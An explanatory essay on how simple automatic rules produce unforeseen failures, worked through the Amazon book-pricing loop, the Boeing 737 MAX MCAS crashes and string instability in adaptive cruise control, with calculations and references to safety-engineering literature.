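# Unanticipated behaviour in real-time autonomous systems that follow simple rules

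## How simple rules produce surprises, shown on a book priced at $23.7 million

A reactive system is an automatic system that chooses its next action from current or very recent inputs, without planning ahead. Thermostats work this way, as do many of the programs that set prices in online shops, trade shares, switch machinery away from a failing power supply or brake a car that is getting close to the one in front. Such systems are fast and cheap, and in the simplest cases anyone can predict the next action from the rule. Yet some have followed their rules exactly and still behaved in ways their designers did not foresee, typically because their surroundings had changed since the designers wrote the rules or because other systems had begun to react to their output.

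A household thermostat follows a decision rule, a fixed mapping from inputs to action. It might switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A designer wrote this rule, but in other systems training produces it. The heating warms the room, and the room's temperature is the thermostat's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the system's actions change the inputs it will act on next. The rule works only within its operating conditions, the surroundings for which people designed and tested it. For example, the sensor must be in the room that the radiator heats, a condition so obvious that nobody would write it down. If someone moves the sensor to a cold hallway that never reaches 21 degrees, the heating never switches off and the living room overheats, even though no part is faulty.

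Each pass round a closed loop multiplies a disturbance, such as a draught or an odd price, by a factor called the loop gain. With a gain of 0.5, a disturbance of 8 units shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1, and soon becomes too small to measure. With a gain of 1.2, the same disturbance grows to about 50 units in ten passes.

Behaviour is unanticipated when the designers did not derive it beforehand. It need not be random, and someone who knew the rules might have derived it by hand in a minute. *Emergent failure in infrastructure systems* distinguishes an unexpected event, a known possibility whose probability people underestimated, from an unanticipated one, a possibility they had not recognised at all. Both depend on the observer. *Looking back and forward* (2024), a review of work on "systems of systems", in which independently run systems operate together, relays the argument that the behaviour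 of the combination can be deducible even if it is unexpected. *System-of-Systems Complexity* (2013) notes that such behaviour is often unforeseen when it first appears, which leaves open that people could expect it the next time.

### Two sellers, two multiplications

In the spring of 2011, a postdoc in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology text from 1992. Eisen, an evolutionary biologist, describes what the postdoc found in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the price of the other new copy as $2,198,177.95.

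Eisen first suspected a joke, but both sellers, profnath and bordeebook, had thousands of customer ratings. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million. He kept watching and worked out their pricing rules from the prices alone. Once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

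Call bordeebook's price at the start of a round B. Then one round goes as follows:

- profnath moves to 0.9983 × B
- bordeebook moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × B, which is about 1.268 × B

The loop gain is therefore about 1.268, so each round raises both prices by nearly 27 per cent. After n rounds bordeebook's price is B × 1.268ⁿ. It doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln 1.268 ≈ 2.9 rounds, or about every three days, since the sellers completed roughly one round a day.

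The formula fits the recorded prices closely. Starting from $2,198,177.95, two rounds give a price within a dollar of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw at the end of his second day, and ten rounds give a price within $50 of the 18 April peak of $23,698,655.93. Running the formula backwards is more speculative. If the loop started at around $135, it needed about 41 rounds to reach $2.2 million, so it may have been running for about six weeks before anyone in Berkeley looked at the price.

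Neither rule is foolish on its own. Eisen thinks profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him more, since a seller who always charges more than a visible rival should sell nothing. His preferred guess is that bordeebook did not own the book and would buy profnath's copy if an order came in, with the 27 per cent markup covering its costs and profit. Bordeebook had far more good customer feedback, and he reasoned that some buyers would pay extra for that. Neither company confirmed any of this, but the arithmetic of the price rise does not depend on it.

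Both rules depended on the rival's price being set independently. If profnath's price had stayed at $100, bordeebook would have set its own at $127.06 and left it there. If bordeebook's price had stayed fixed, profnath would have undercut it once and stopped. Each program would therefore have passed any test against a fixed list of competitors' prices, however long. The condition failed when the two sellers based their prices on each other's, because each program's input then depended on its own last output.

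Multiplying the two sellers' factors and checking whether the product was below 1 would have caught this. Neither seller could see the other's factor, but either could have run its program for a few simulated weeks against a rival that undercuts, which was not an unusual strategy. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, relayed from the Financial Times a year later that sellers could use third-party software to keep their prices, say, $1 below their rivals'. Against a competitor that prices at 0.9983 times the seller's own price, any markup above about 0.17 per cent puts the product over 1, so Bordeebook's 27 per cent markup could not work with a rival that tracked its price. A pricing program that learns its rule may have no such factor to check.

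Prices can still collapse when the product of the two sellers' multipliers is below 1. Two sellers who each charge 0.9983 times the other's price have a product of about 0.9966, so their prices halve every 204 rounds and approach zero unless the sellers set a minimum price.

Eisen's diagnosis was that the programs lacked a "sanity check" on the prices they produced. Suppose bordeebook had set a ceiling of $200. Starting from $134.97, the loop would have reached it in the second round, and from then on bordeebook would have asked $200 and profnath $199.66. That one ceiling would have stopped both prices from rising, spared the two companies some embarrassment and, if it also alerted a person, revealed the problem within days. But because the factors would still multiply to 1.268, the prices would stay at an arbitrary limit permanently, regardless of what the book costs or what buyers will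 pay. To remove the loop itself, bordeebook would have had to base its price on something that price did not affect, such as its own purchase cost or the price of used copies.

The actual change was weaker than a cap. On 19 April somebody lowered profnath's price to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. RealClearMarkets' *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), a repost of a CNN report, listed the new book at $976.98 the following Monday, and Eisen thought the price was escalating again. He was probably right, although the old factors don't fully explain the rise, since six daily rounds from $134.97 would give about $562. Perhaps the rounds had sped up, a factor had changed, or a third seller had joined in.

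### Simple machines, complicated ground

The idea that complicated behaviour can come from a simple rule is much older than online bookselling. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, described an ant crossing a beach towards its nest. It angles up a steep little dune and goes round a pebble. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe, and could be mistaken for the track of a skier or of a boat beating upwind. Simon hypothesised that the complexity lies in the surface of the beach, and that the ant may need only a few responses, such as climbing steep slopes diagonally and going round obstacles. He called this an empirical claim, which holds if a few simple properties account for the behaviour, and went on to apply it to human thinking.

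Simon also mentions a weakness of the ant that matters more for engineering than his main thesis does. The ant deals with each obstacle as it arrives, without much thought for the next, so it is easy to trap in deep detours. Finding those traps requires studying the beach rather than the ant, so an engineer with a reactive rule has to decide which environments to test it in. The booksellers' case is more complicated because each seller's environment was the other seller, who reacted to what it did, while Simon's beach does not react to the ant.

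The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made the same argument with imaginary machines in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, and each sensor drives the motor on its own side, faster in brighter light. When a lamp is to the left, the left motor speeds up and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If the two wires are crossed, it turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches. Onlookers tend to call the first vehicle cowardly and the second aggressive, but Braitenberg's point was that the builder had only wired sensors to motors. Later vehicles have sensors whose effect rises with the light up to a point and then falls, and the only way to find out what some of these vehicles will do seems to be to run them.

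Braitenberg drew from this a law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis", meaning that it is easier to build such a mechanism than to work it out from its behaviour. Cosma Shalizi discusses the law in a review of Braitenberg's book. Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules in a few days, but there were only two sellers, each using a constant factor, and he had their prices to the cent. He noted that with more than two sellers, stranger things could happen and the pattern would be harder to work out.

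Rodney Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, turned the idea into a way of building real machines. Robots of the time usually passed information along a chain from sensing through mapping and planning to motor control, with the robot's action on its surroundings "closing the feedback loop". Brooks instead stacked complete behaviours in layers. The bottom layer only avoids contact with objects. In the module he prints, every point the sonar detects acts as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the robot moves along the sum of the forces. A second layer makes the robot wander, and a third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Higher layers can suppress the outputs of lower ones, which otherwise run as if the higher layers did not exist. One of Brooks's starting assumptions is that complex behaviour may simply reflect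 a complex environment, and that an observer, rather than the designer, may see complexity in the creature.

Brooks offered this as a way to make robots robust. His team debugged the bottom layer thoroughly and then never altered it, so the robot still avoided the furniture when a higher layer responded late. But this procedure only establishes how the bottom layer behaves by itself. Once another layer feeds data into its internal connections, the bottom layer operates under new conditions, and its earlier record is only partial evidence of how the layers will behave together.

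### Whether designers could have known

Simon, Braitenberg and Brooks explain where the complexity comes from but leave open how much of it a careful designer could foresee. People disagree sharply about this.

The best-known pessimist, the sociologist Charles Perrow, thinks that serious accidents are inevitable sooner or later, and in that sense normal, in any technology that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. He developed this view, now called normal accident theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from a US health agency, describes interactive complexity as the condition in which no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. Tight coupling means that a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time, with little slack for anyone to step in. A reference article on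 the theory, also called *Normal Accidents*, contrasts a dam, where the parts are so tightly coupled that nobody can isolate a failed component before it brings down others, with a university, where unexpected interactions are common but a substitute can take an absent teacher's class. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, also argues that the standard remedy of extra warnings and safeguards adds complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to bring about the meltdown.

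Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" reply that some organisations run hazardous and complicated technology for long periods with very few accidents. They credit training, spare capacity and a habit of taking small anomalies seriously. This seems a fair objection to the word "inevitable". But these practices rely on people who are watching and have time to act, and automatic systems tend to remove both the attention and the time. The book sellers had time, since each round of repricing took a whole day, but apparently nobody was watching.

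The case fits Perrow's theory only in part. As he would predict, neither seller could foresee the effect of its own price change. But two multiplications are far simpler than a nuclear plant, and the coupling was loose enough for a person to intervene on any of the days that Eisen spent reloading the page. Surprises evidently do not require much complexity. The tightness of the coupling, Perrow's second property, seems to govern the size of the damage, because it determines how many rounds the loop completes before someone can stop it.

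John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, makes a similar diagnosis but is more hopeful. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he writes that failures nobody predicted from the components or the design "all come down to ignorance", which engineers can reduce. Designers may not know every requirement they will care about in the finished system, everything each component can do, or every way the components interact. A system can therefore fail even after engineers have verified every part. They might prove that A and B together deliver one property and that A and C together deliver another, but some behaviour of C that nobody considered then disrupts the interaction between A and B. On the book page, no setting in either program expressed the requirement that a buyer could afford the price, and nobody had considered how the programs would interact.

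Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems?*, shows how a machine can help to find such gaps. His example is the self-checking pair, a common safeguard in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker shuts the pair down if the results differ. An obvious weakness is that both processors might fail and give the same wrong answer. To look for others, Rushby ran a model checker, a program that searches a design for cases that violate a requirement, on an abstract description of the pair. Whenever the search found a failure, he added an assumption that ruled it out and searched again. After four assumptions, the search found no more failures. In one of the failures it had found, both processors are healthy, but the part that distributes the input sends each of them a different wrong value, and the calculation happens to give the same result for both. The checker then passes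 on a wrong answer. This case is easy to fix once it is known, because each processor can send its input to the checker along with its result.

Rushby adds that the usual shortcut, testing the design with a simple stand-in calculation such as x + 1, would have hidden the problem, because x + 1 never gives the same output for two different inputs. Testing a bookseller's program against a rival with a fixed price would hide its problem in a similar way, because the rival's price would not respond to the program's changes.

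Rushby does not claim that ignorance can be eliminated. Verification works on simplified descriptions, and for some systems no accurate description is simpler than the system itself. He concedes in his slides that "widespread emergent misbehavior seems inevitable", so he also wants barriers between components, monitors that shut down a misbehaving part, and designs that adapt to any misbehaviour these measures miss. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011) cites Rushby in accepting that some complexity comes from lack of knowledge, but argues that coalitions of large software systems are inherently complex and impossible to predict completely, because the relationships between their members change with their use and surroundings.

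The two positions differ less than they appear to. Rushby's view seems right when the relationships stay the same, as they did for at least ten rounds on Amazon, because studying them is then worthwhile. If the relationships keep changing, engineers have to study them again after each change, and some changes will affect the system before engineers have studied them.

In *Autonomics* (2019), computer scientists David Harel, Assaf Marron and Joseph Sifakis give reasons to expect such changes. They attribute the unpredictability of an autonomous system's surroundings to the designers' limited control over them, to new objects and events in the world, and to the exponential number of combinations. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations, and a city street has more than thirty. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2020), Marron, Limonad and colleagues,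 including Harel, add other reasons. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money. Owners take a product to places its developers never considered, and may not install updates. Attackers look for conditions that nobody prepared for.

All this is a good argument against relying on a list of situations, but it does little to excuse the two booksellers, whose failure did not depend on a rare combination of circumstances. The product of their pricing factors was above 1 whatever the starting price, so a single calculation about the loop would have covered every case.

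For conditions missing from the list, Marron and colleagues suggest giving systems a few general instructions, such as slowing down when they cannot interpret what is happening. They also suggest that systems record their own history, so that they do not keep repeating a failed action, like a fly trying to escape through a window pane. A pricing program with a record of its last ten prices could have flagged that the price of a 1992 textbook was rising 27 per cent a day. Someone would still have had to decide how steep a rise counts as strange, and the right threshold would be different for a book whose author had just won a Nobel Prize.

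## The Boeing 737 MAX trim system that acted repeatedly on one false sensor

Unlike the booksellers' pricing programs, the trim software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a limit, but it applied to each action separately, and the software could repeat the action. On two new aircraft, the software kept pushing the nose down because of one bad sensor on each. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

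An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing called the stabiliser. Pilots tilt it, which is called trimming, with thumb switches on the control wheel so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the control column. The column moves the elevators, smaller hinged surfaces at the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser tilts far enough the wrong way, the elevators may be unable to counteract it.

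Boeing mounted the 737 MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up to keep them clear of the ground, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. This placement made the nose tend to rise at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. In a turn that the regulator requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken, although the rules require a smooth force. Boeing considered adding small vanes to the wing, found them unsatisfactory, and settled on software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

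### The rule

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined how the design had won approval, and the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) gives the rule as Boeing delivered it:

- MCAS acts only when the autopilot is off, the flaps (wing panels that extend for take-off and landing) are fully in, and the angle of attack from one sensor is above a threshold that depends on speed.
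- It then moves the stabiliser nose-down, by at most 2.5 degrees.
- When the reading falls below the threshold, it moves the stabiliser back.
- The pilots' trim switches stop or reverse the movement at any time. If the reading is still high five seconds after the pilots trim, MCAS acts again.

This closed loop is sensible when the sensor works. The nose comes down, the reading falls and MCAS reverses the correction. But although the aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor reads 20 degrees too high, the nose can drop a long way before the reading falls below the threshold that ends the correction, and the reading may never fall that far. The pilots can still interrupt the correction with their switches, but doing so also starts the five-second wait for the next one.

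According to the NTSB's description, if a pilot had held the nose up with the column and never touched the trim switches, the system would have moved the stabilizer only once, by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would immediately use the switches to relieve a heavy force on the column.

### Eleven minutes from Jakarta

On 28 October, after several days of faults on the captain's speed and altitude displays, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. According to the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019), the engineer lacked the recommended test equipment, used an alternative check and did not record its results. On the next flight, and on flight 610 the following morning, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right.

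The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started as flight 610's nose lifted off the runway and continued for most of the flight. Within 40 seconds, the crew also got alerts that the speed readings and then the altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. MCAS had not yet activated because the flaps were extended.

Just under two minutes after take-off, the flaps were fully retracted and the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 on the trim scale, where one unit is roughly a degree. The captain asked for some flap again, and the crew trimmed nose-up. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, though nothing suggests the crew knew this. For the next two and a half minutes, KNKT lists only some automatic trim movements that it does not attribute to MCAS, most lasting a second or two.

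The flaps then retracted fully a second time, with no discussion on the voice recording, and MCAS activated at once. The log records 26 nose-down activations over the next six and a half minutes, until the recording stopped. The captain countered the first 21. In one case, MCAS trimmed down for six seconds, he trimmed up for seven and then for one more, and MCAS started again five seconds after he let go. He kept countering MCAS for more than five minutes, and the trim readings stayed between 4.5 and 6.3.

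The first officer, meanwhile, was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He took over a minute to find it after the captain asked for it, and nearly three minutes later he was still reading it aloud between calls from a controller who kept giving them new headings. The captain then asked him to fly. KNKT's account of the handover includes the captain's request and the first officer's acknowledgement, but no mention of trim.

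The trim stood at 5.4 when the first officer's first activation began. The log, in Universal Time, continues as follows:

| Activation began | Nose-down trim lasted | Trim fell to | First officer trimmed up for | Trim then | Pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s | 3.5 | – |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 | 1 s, then 4 s | 3.4 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
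| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s | – | 93 lb (42 kg) |
| 23:31:53 | to the end of the recording | – | – | – | – |

By 23:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The flight data recording ended eight seconds later.

### Adding up the limited movements

Every movement in the table was within the limit of 2.5 degrees. The four measured movements were 2.0, 0.6, 2.1 and 1.0 units, or 5.7 in total. The first officer reversed about 0.6 units, leaving a net loss of 5.1, which accounts for the fall from 5.4 to 0.3.

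If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down in each round and the pilot reverses u degrees of that, the stabiliser ends up n × (2.5 − u) degrees further nose-down after n rounds. If the pilot reverses 2 degrees each time, it moves a net half a degree per round, or 5 degrees in ten rounds. At flight 610's rate of about 16 seconds a round, ten rounds would take a little over two and a half minutes. To stay level, the pilot has to reverse the whole movement every time, for as long as the sensor reads high and the flaps are retracted.

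The captain countered MCAS 21 times. While he was flying, it applied nose-down trim for a total of 96 seconds. At about a quarter of a unit per second, the rate implied by the table, it moved the stabiliser about 24 units, nearly ten times the limit for a single activation. He reversed almost all of that movement with the thumb switch. Short presses were the worst response, because a one-second press restored only about a tenth of a unit and still allowed MCAS to make another full movement five seconds later.

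Unlike the booksellers' loop, which multiplied an error and would have been harmless with a loop gain below 1, MCAS repeated a fixed error and the repetitions added up, which can happen at any gain. A cap on the size of each step only limits how fast the total grows. Boeing needed a limit on the total, such as a maximum distance between the stabiliser and the position where the pilots had last left it in balance. The designers could have put this limit in the rule itself or in a runtime monitor, a separate check that overrides or halts a running system at a set limit.

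### The Ethiopian flight and the argument about its crew

Shortly after flight 302 lifted off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. Once the flaps were retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and he reversed that second movement but not what remained of the first.

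The crew then discussed and apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* notes that the next automatic command did not move the stabiliser, so the switches worked. But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim while the aircraft was still nose-heavy. That left only the hand-turned trim wheels, and the crew had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder picked up two brief nose-up trims, and MCAS acted again five seconds later. The nose-up trims suggest that somebody had switched the motor back on.

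AVweb rejects the claim that the pilots followed Boeing's guidance, and parts of the record support AVweb's view. Boeing's procedure for a runaway stabiliser includes disengaging the automatic throttle, and after the Lion Air crash the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had told crews to leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of the official investigation, records that the engines stayed at take-off thrust and that opposing MCAS became increasingly difficult and finally impossible. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, American and French investigators objected that it paid too little attention to how the crew performed.

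The objection seems fair as an account of that flight, but it is a weak defence of the design. If a system is safe only when pilots promptly carry out a particular procedure, its designers need evidence that pilots will do so in the conditions the failure creates. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said the crews in both accidents did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would.

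### How the authority grew, and what Boeing assumed about pilots

MCAS began as a much weaker system. The House committee found that the original version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, worked only at higher speeds, and needed both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, the load that builds up in a tight turn, to activate. A false angle-of-attack reading in an ordinary climb probably would not have activated it.

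In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, just over four times the old limit. The rule that the NTSB describes has no G-force condition, so by then one false sensor reading could activate MCAS. On the day Boeing's managers approved the change, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

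Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept its classification of "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification rested on the assumption that pilots would notice an unwanted stabiliser movement because of the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column, and would immediately trim the force away. It also rested on the assumption that they would recognise continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches.

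In an internal document of July 2015, Boeing gave a typical pilot reaction time of about four seconds and warned that a reaction slower than ten seconds was "catastrophic" because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. The warning came from a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react. The House committee found that Boeing repeated the figures in six updates of the document and never gave them to the FAA.

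A rough comparison with the accident recordings shows that both crews were at first slower than Boeing's slow case. Flight 610's crew began to trim against the first activation 11 seconds after it started, and flight 302's captain after about 12. But once flight 610's captain had felt the movement a few times, he reacted about as fast as Boeing had assumed. The 21 activations he faced lasted 4.6 seconds on average, and nearly all ended because he trimmed. Even so, KNKT's narrative contains no sign that he ever treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser. One likely reason is that the movement was not continuous but stopped whenever he pressed the switch, as if ordinary trimming could deal with it.

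Nobody had tested how the failure would look from the cockpit. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would, but left out the false sensor reading that would trigger it, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no speed or altitude alerts. On the real flights the false reading set off all of these. Most of them pointed to an airspeed problem, and the first officer went looking for the airspeed checklist. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors would have been more useful, but The Seattle Times reports that a software fault, which Boeing had known about since 2017, had disabled it for most customers, including both airlines. A better test would have fed one false sensor reading into the simulator for several minutes with an unbriefed crew. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that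 could accompany a failure whenever they assume pilots will respond promptly.

The strongest evidence in Boeing's favour comes from the evening before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. After several activations, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it out again and flew on to Jakarta with manual trim. The flight showed that pilots could respond as Boeing had assumed, but this crew did so only after several activations, and they were the only one of the three crews to manage it successfully. After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light to the engineer, so the maintenance that night dealt with those and left the sensor alone.

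Boeing employees had asked about both weaknesses during the plane's development. In December 2015, an employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, another employee wrote, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down at once if the reading was faulty. That same week, an engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is much like what happened on flight 610 28 months later.

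### The redesign

Boeing announced three changes to the rule. MCAS now acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, acts only once in response to an erroneous reading, and never commands more trim than the pilots can override with the control column.

Comparing the sensors removes the trigger in both accidents, since a comparison would easily detect differences of 21 and 59 degrees. It would not help if both sensors were wrong in the same way. The restriction to one activation covers that case by limiting the total movement, because the system can no longer push the nose down again after the pilot trims. The cap on authority is for a crew who do not trim at all, or who are too busy with other alarms to work out what is happening, because it lets them hold the nose up by pulling back on the control column. On flight 610, either of the first two changes would probably have been enough by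 itself.

Boeing had already built safeguards into an earlier MCAS, on its KC-46 refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation and had limited power, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

The drawback of comparing the sensors is that when their readings disagree, MCAS stays off and the crew fly without the correction Boeing added it to provide. Staying off is the system's safe default, the action it takes when its data is unreliable or it has a fault. This default works well here because an airliner rarely gets close to a stall, and a pilot who does can still use the control column.

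## Adaptive cruise control that amplifies braking along a line of cars

The 737 MAX crashes started with a false sensor reading, but adaptive cruise control (ACC) can go wrong even when every sensor is accurate and every car keeps a safe distance. ACC holds the driver's chosen speed and, behind a slower car, uses a sensor such as radar to follow at a set gap. A single car with ACC usually follows smoothly. In a line of such cars, light braking at the front can turn into hard braking at the back.

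### How a smooth follower overshoots

Manufacturers do not publish their control programs, but most ACC systems aim for a constant time gap, according to Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a review of theory and road tests. The time gap is the number of seconds the car would need to cover the distance to the car ahead at its current speed. A simple decision rule of this kind sets the acceleration a:

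a = k1 × (gap − τv) + k2 × (v_lead − v)

Here v is the car's own speed, v_lead is the speed of the car ahead and τ is the desired time gap. The first term corrects the distance and the second matches the speeds, while k1 and k2 set how strongly the car responds to each error. With k1 = 0.1, k2 = 0.3 and τ = 1.5 seconds, a car that is 10 metres too close but moving at the same speed as the car ahead brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared.

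If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 45 metres apart, and the first abruptly slows to 27, the second should end up at 27 with a gap of 40.5 metres. The gap should therefore shrink by 4.5 metres. But the second car takes 5.6 seconds to slow to 27, and by then the gap has shrunk by 6.5 metres. The car is now 2 metres too close, and it can widen the gap only by driving more slowly than the car ahead. Its speed falls to a minimum of about 26.7 after nine seconds and then settles at 27.

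A passenger would hardly notice the extra 0.3 drop in speed. But the third car follows one that slowed to 26.7, so its own speed falls to about 26.5.

A car is locally stable if it returns to steady following after a disturbance, provided the car ahead holds its speed. A line of cars is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car. A car following the rule above is locally stable for any positive k1, k2 and τ, but string stability is harder to achieve.

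### A test for string stability

Imagine that the lead car's speed rises and falls in a regular wave, with a full cycle every 2π/ω seconds. Any small disturbance is a sum of such waves, so it is enough to find out which of them grow. Because the gap changes at the rate v_lead − v, differentiating the rule once with respect to time removes the gap and leaves only speeds:

v″ + (k1τ + k2)v′ + k1v = k2v_lead′ + k1v_lead

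Each differentiation multiplies the height of a wave by ω and shifts it by a quarter of a cycle. Two shifts turn the wave upside down, so the v″ term subtracts from the k1v term. The v′ term is a quarter of a cycle out of step with both, and it combines with them like the second short side of a right-angled triangle. The right-hand side works the same way. By Pythagoras, the gain, meaning the follower's swing in speed divided by the leader's, is given by:

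gain² = (k1² + k2²ω²) ÷ ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1τ + k2)²ω²)

The wave does not grow if the bottom of this fraction is at least as large as the top. Multiplying out, cancelling and dividing by k1ω² turns that condition into:

ω²/k1 + k1τ² + 2k2τ ≥ 2

The first term helps, but for very slow waves it shrinks to nothing. The condition therefore holds for every wave only if:

k1τ² + 2k2τ ≥ 2

Korbmacher and colleagues' general condition for car-following rules reduces to the same test. The test also explains why designers use a time gap rather than a fixed distance. A car that keeps the same distance at every speed has τ = 0, so the left side of the test is zero whatever the values of k1 and k2. Studies in the mid-1990s ruled out fixed spacing for this reason.

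In the example, the left side is 0.225 + 0.9 = 1.125, well below 2. Waves grow if their cycle is longer than about 21 seconds and shrink if it is shorter. Growth is fastest at a cycle of about 32 seconds, where each car multiplies the swing by about 1.08, making it about 2.1 times as large after ten cars. That gain per car is far below the booksellers' 1.27 per round, but a busy motorway lane holds many more than ten cars. A tester who varied the lead car's speed only in quick ripples would see the follower smooth them out and might conclude that the controller did not amplify braking.

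### What stability costs

With the same k1 and k2, the left side reaches 2 at a time gap of about 2.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a five-metre car with a 1.5-second gap takes up 50 metres of road, so a lane can carry 2,160 cars an hour. With a 2.4-second gap, each car takes up 77 metres and the lane carries about 1,400 cars an hour, 35 per cent fewer. The longer gap would also fall outside the range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds that Korbmacher and colleagues quote from the international ACC standard, ISO 15622, and would give other drivers more room to cut in.

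Alternatively, a designer could keep the 1.5-second gap and raise k2 from 0.3 to about 0.6. This doesn't reduce road capacity, but the car then brakes and accelerates twice as hard in response to any difference in speed. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability of commercial systems to this trade-off, because manufacturers have preferred smooth, comfortable driving, which makes the cars slow to respond. That choice is reasonable for the buyer, since the instability mostly affects the people behind.

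### Seven commercial cars

Early simulations gave much more promising results. In one that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, equipping a fifth of vehicles with adaptive cruise control almost eliminated congestion. But the modellers had to assume a control rule, and an assumed rule may respond faster than the one in a real car.

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. A lead car changed speed on a fixed schedule while the test car followed with ACC on. In one test, the lead car alternated between 55 and 49 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. The researchers used GPS records to estimate k1, k2, the time gap and the sensor delay for each model at its shortest and longest gap settings. All fourteen combinations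 of model and setting were string unstable.

The scores below are the left side of the test, worked out from those estimates. A string-stable car needs at least 2.

| Car | Shortest time gap | Score | Longest time gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full-size saloon | 0.82 s | 0.59 | 2.05 s | 0.74 |
| B, compact saloon | 0.73 s | 0.30 | 2.02 s | 0.56 |
| C, hybrid hatchback | 0.91 s | 0.51 | 1.99 s | 0.67 |
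| D, compact SUV | 0.54 s | 0.32 | 1.85 s | 0.89 |
| E, compact SUV | 1.13 s | 0.44 | 1.79 s | 0.68 |
| F, mid-size SUV | 0.70 s | 0.30 | 1.73 s | 0.69 |
| G, full-size SUV | 0.55 s | 0.30 | 1.76 s | 0.60 |

None of the cars comes close. The scores are also too favourable, because they leave out the sensor delay of 0.15 to 1 second, which has much the same effect as a shorter time gap. Choosing the longest setting has limited benefit. In car A, it more than doubles the time gap, but the estimated k2 falls by half, which cancels most of the improvement.

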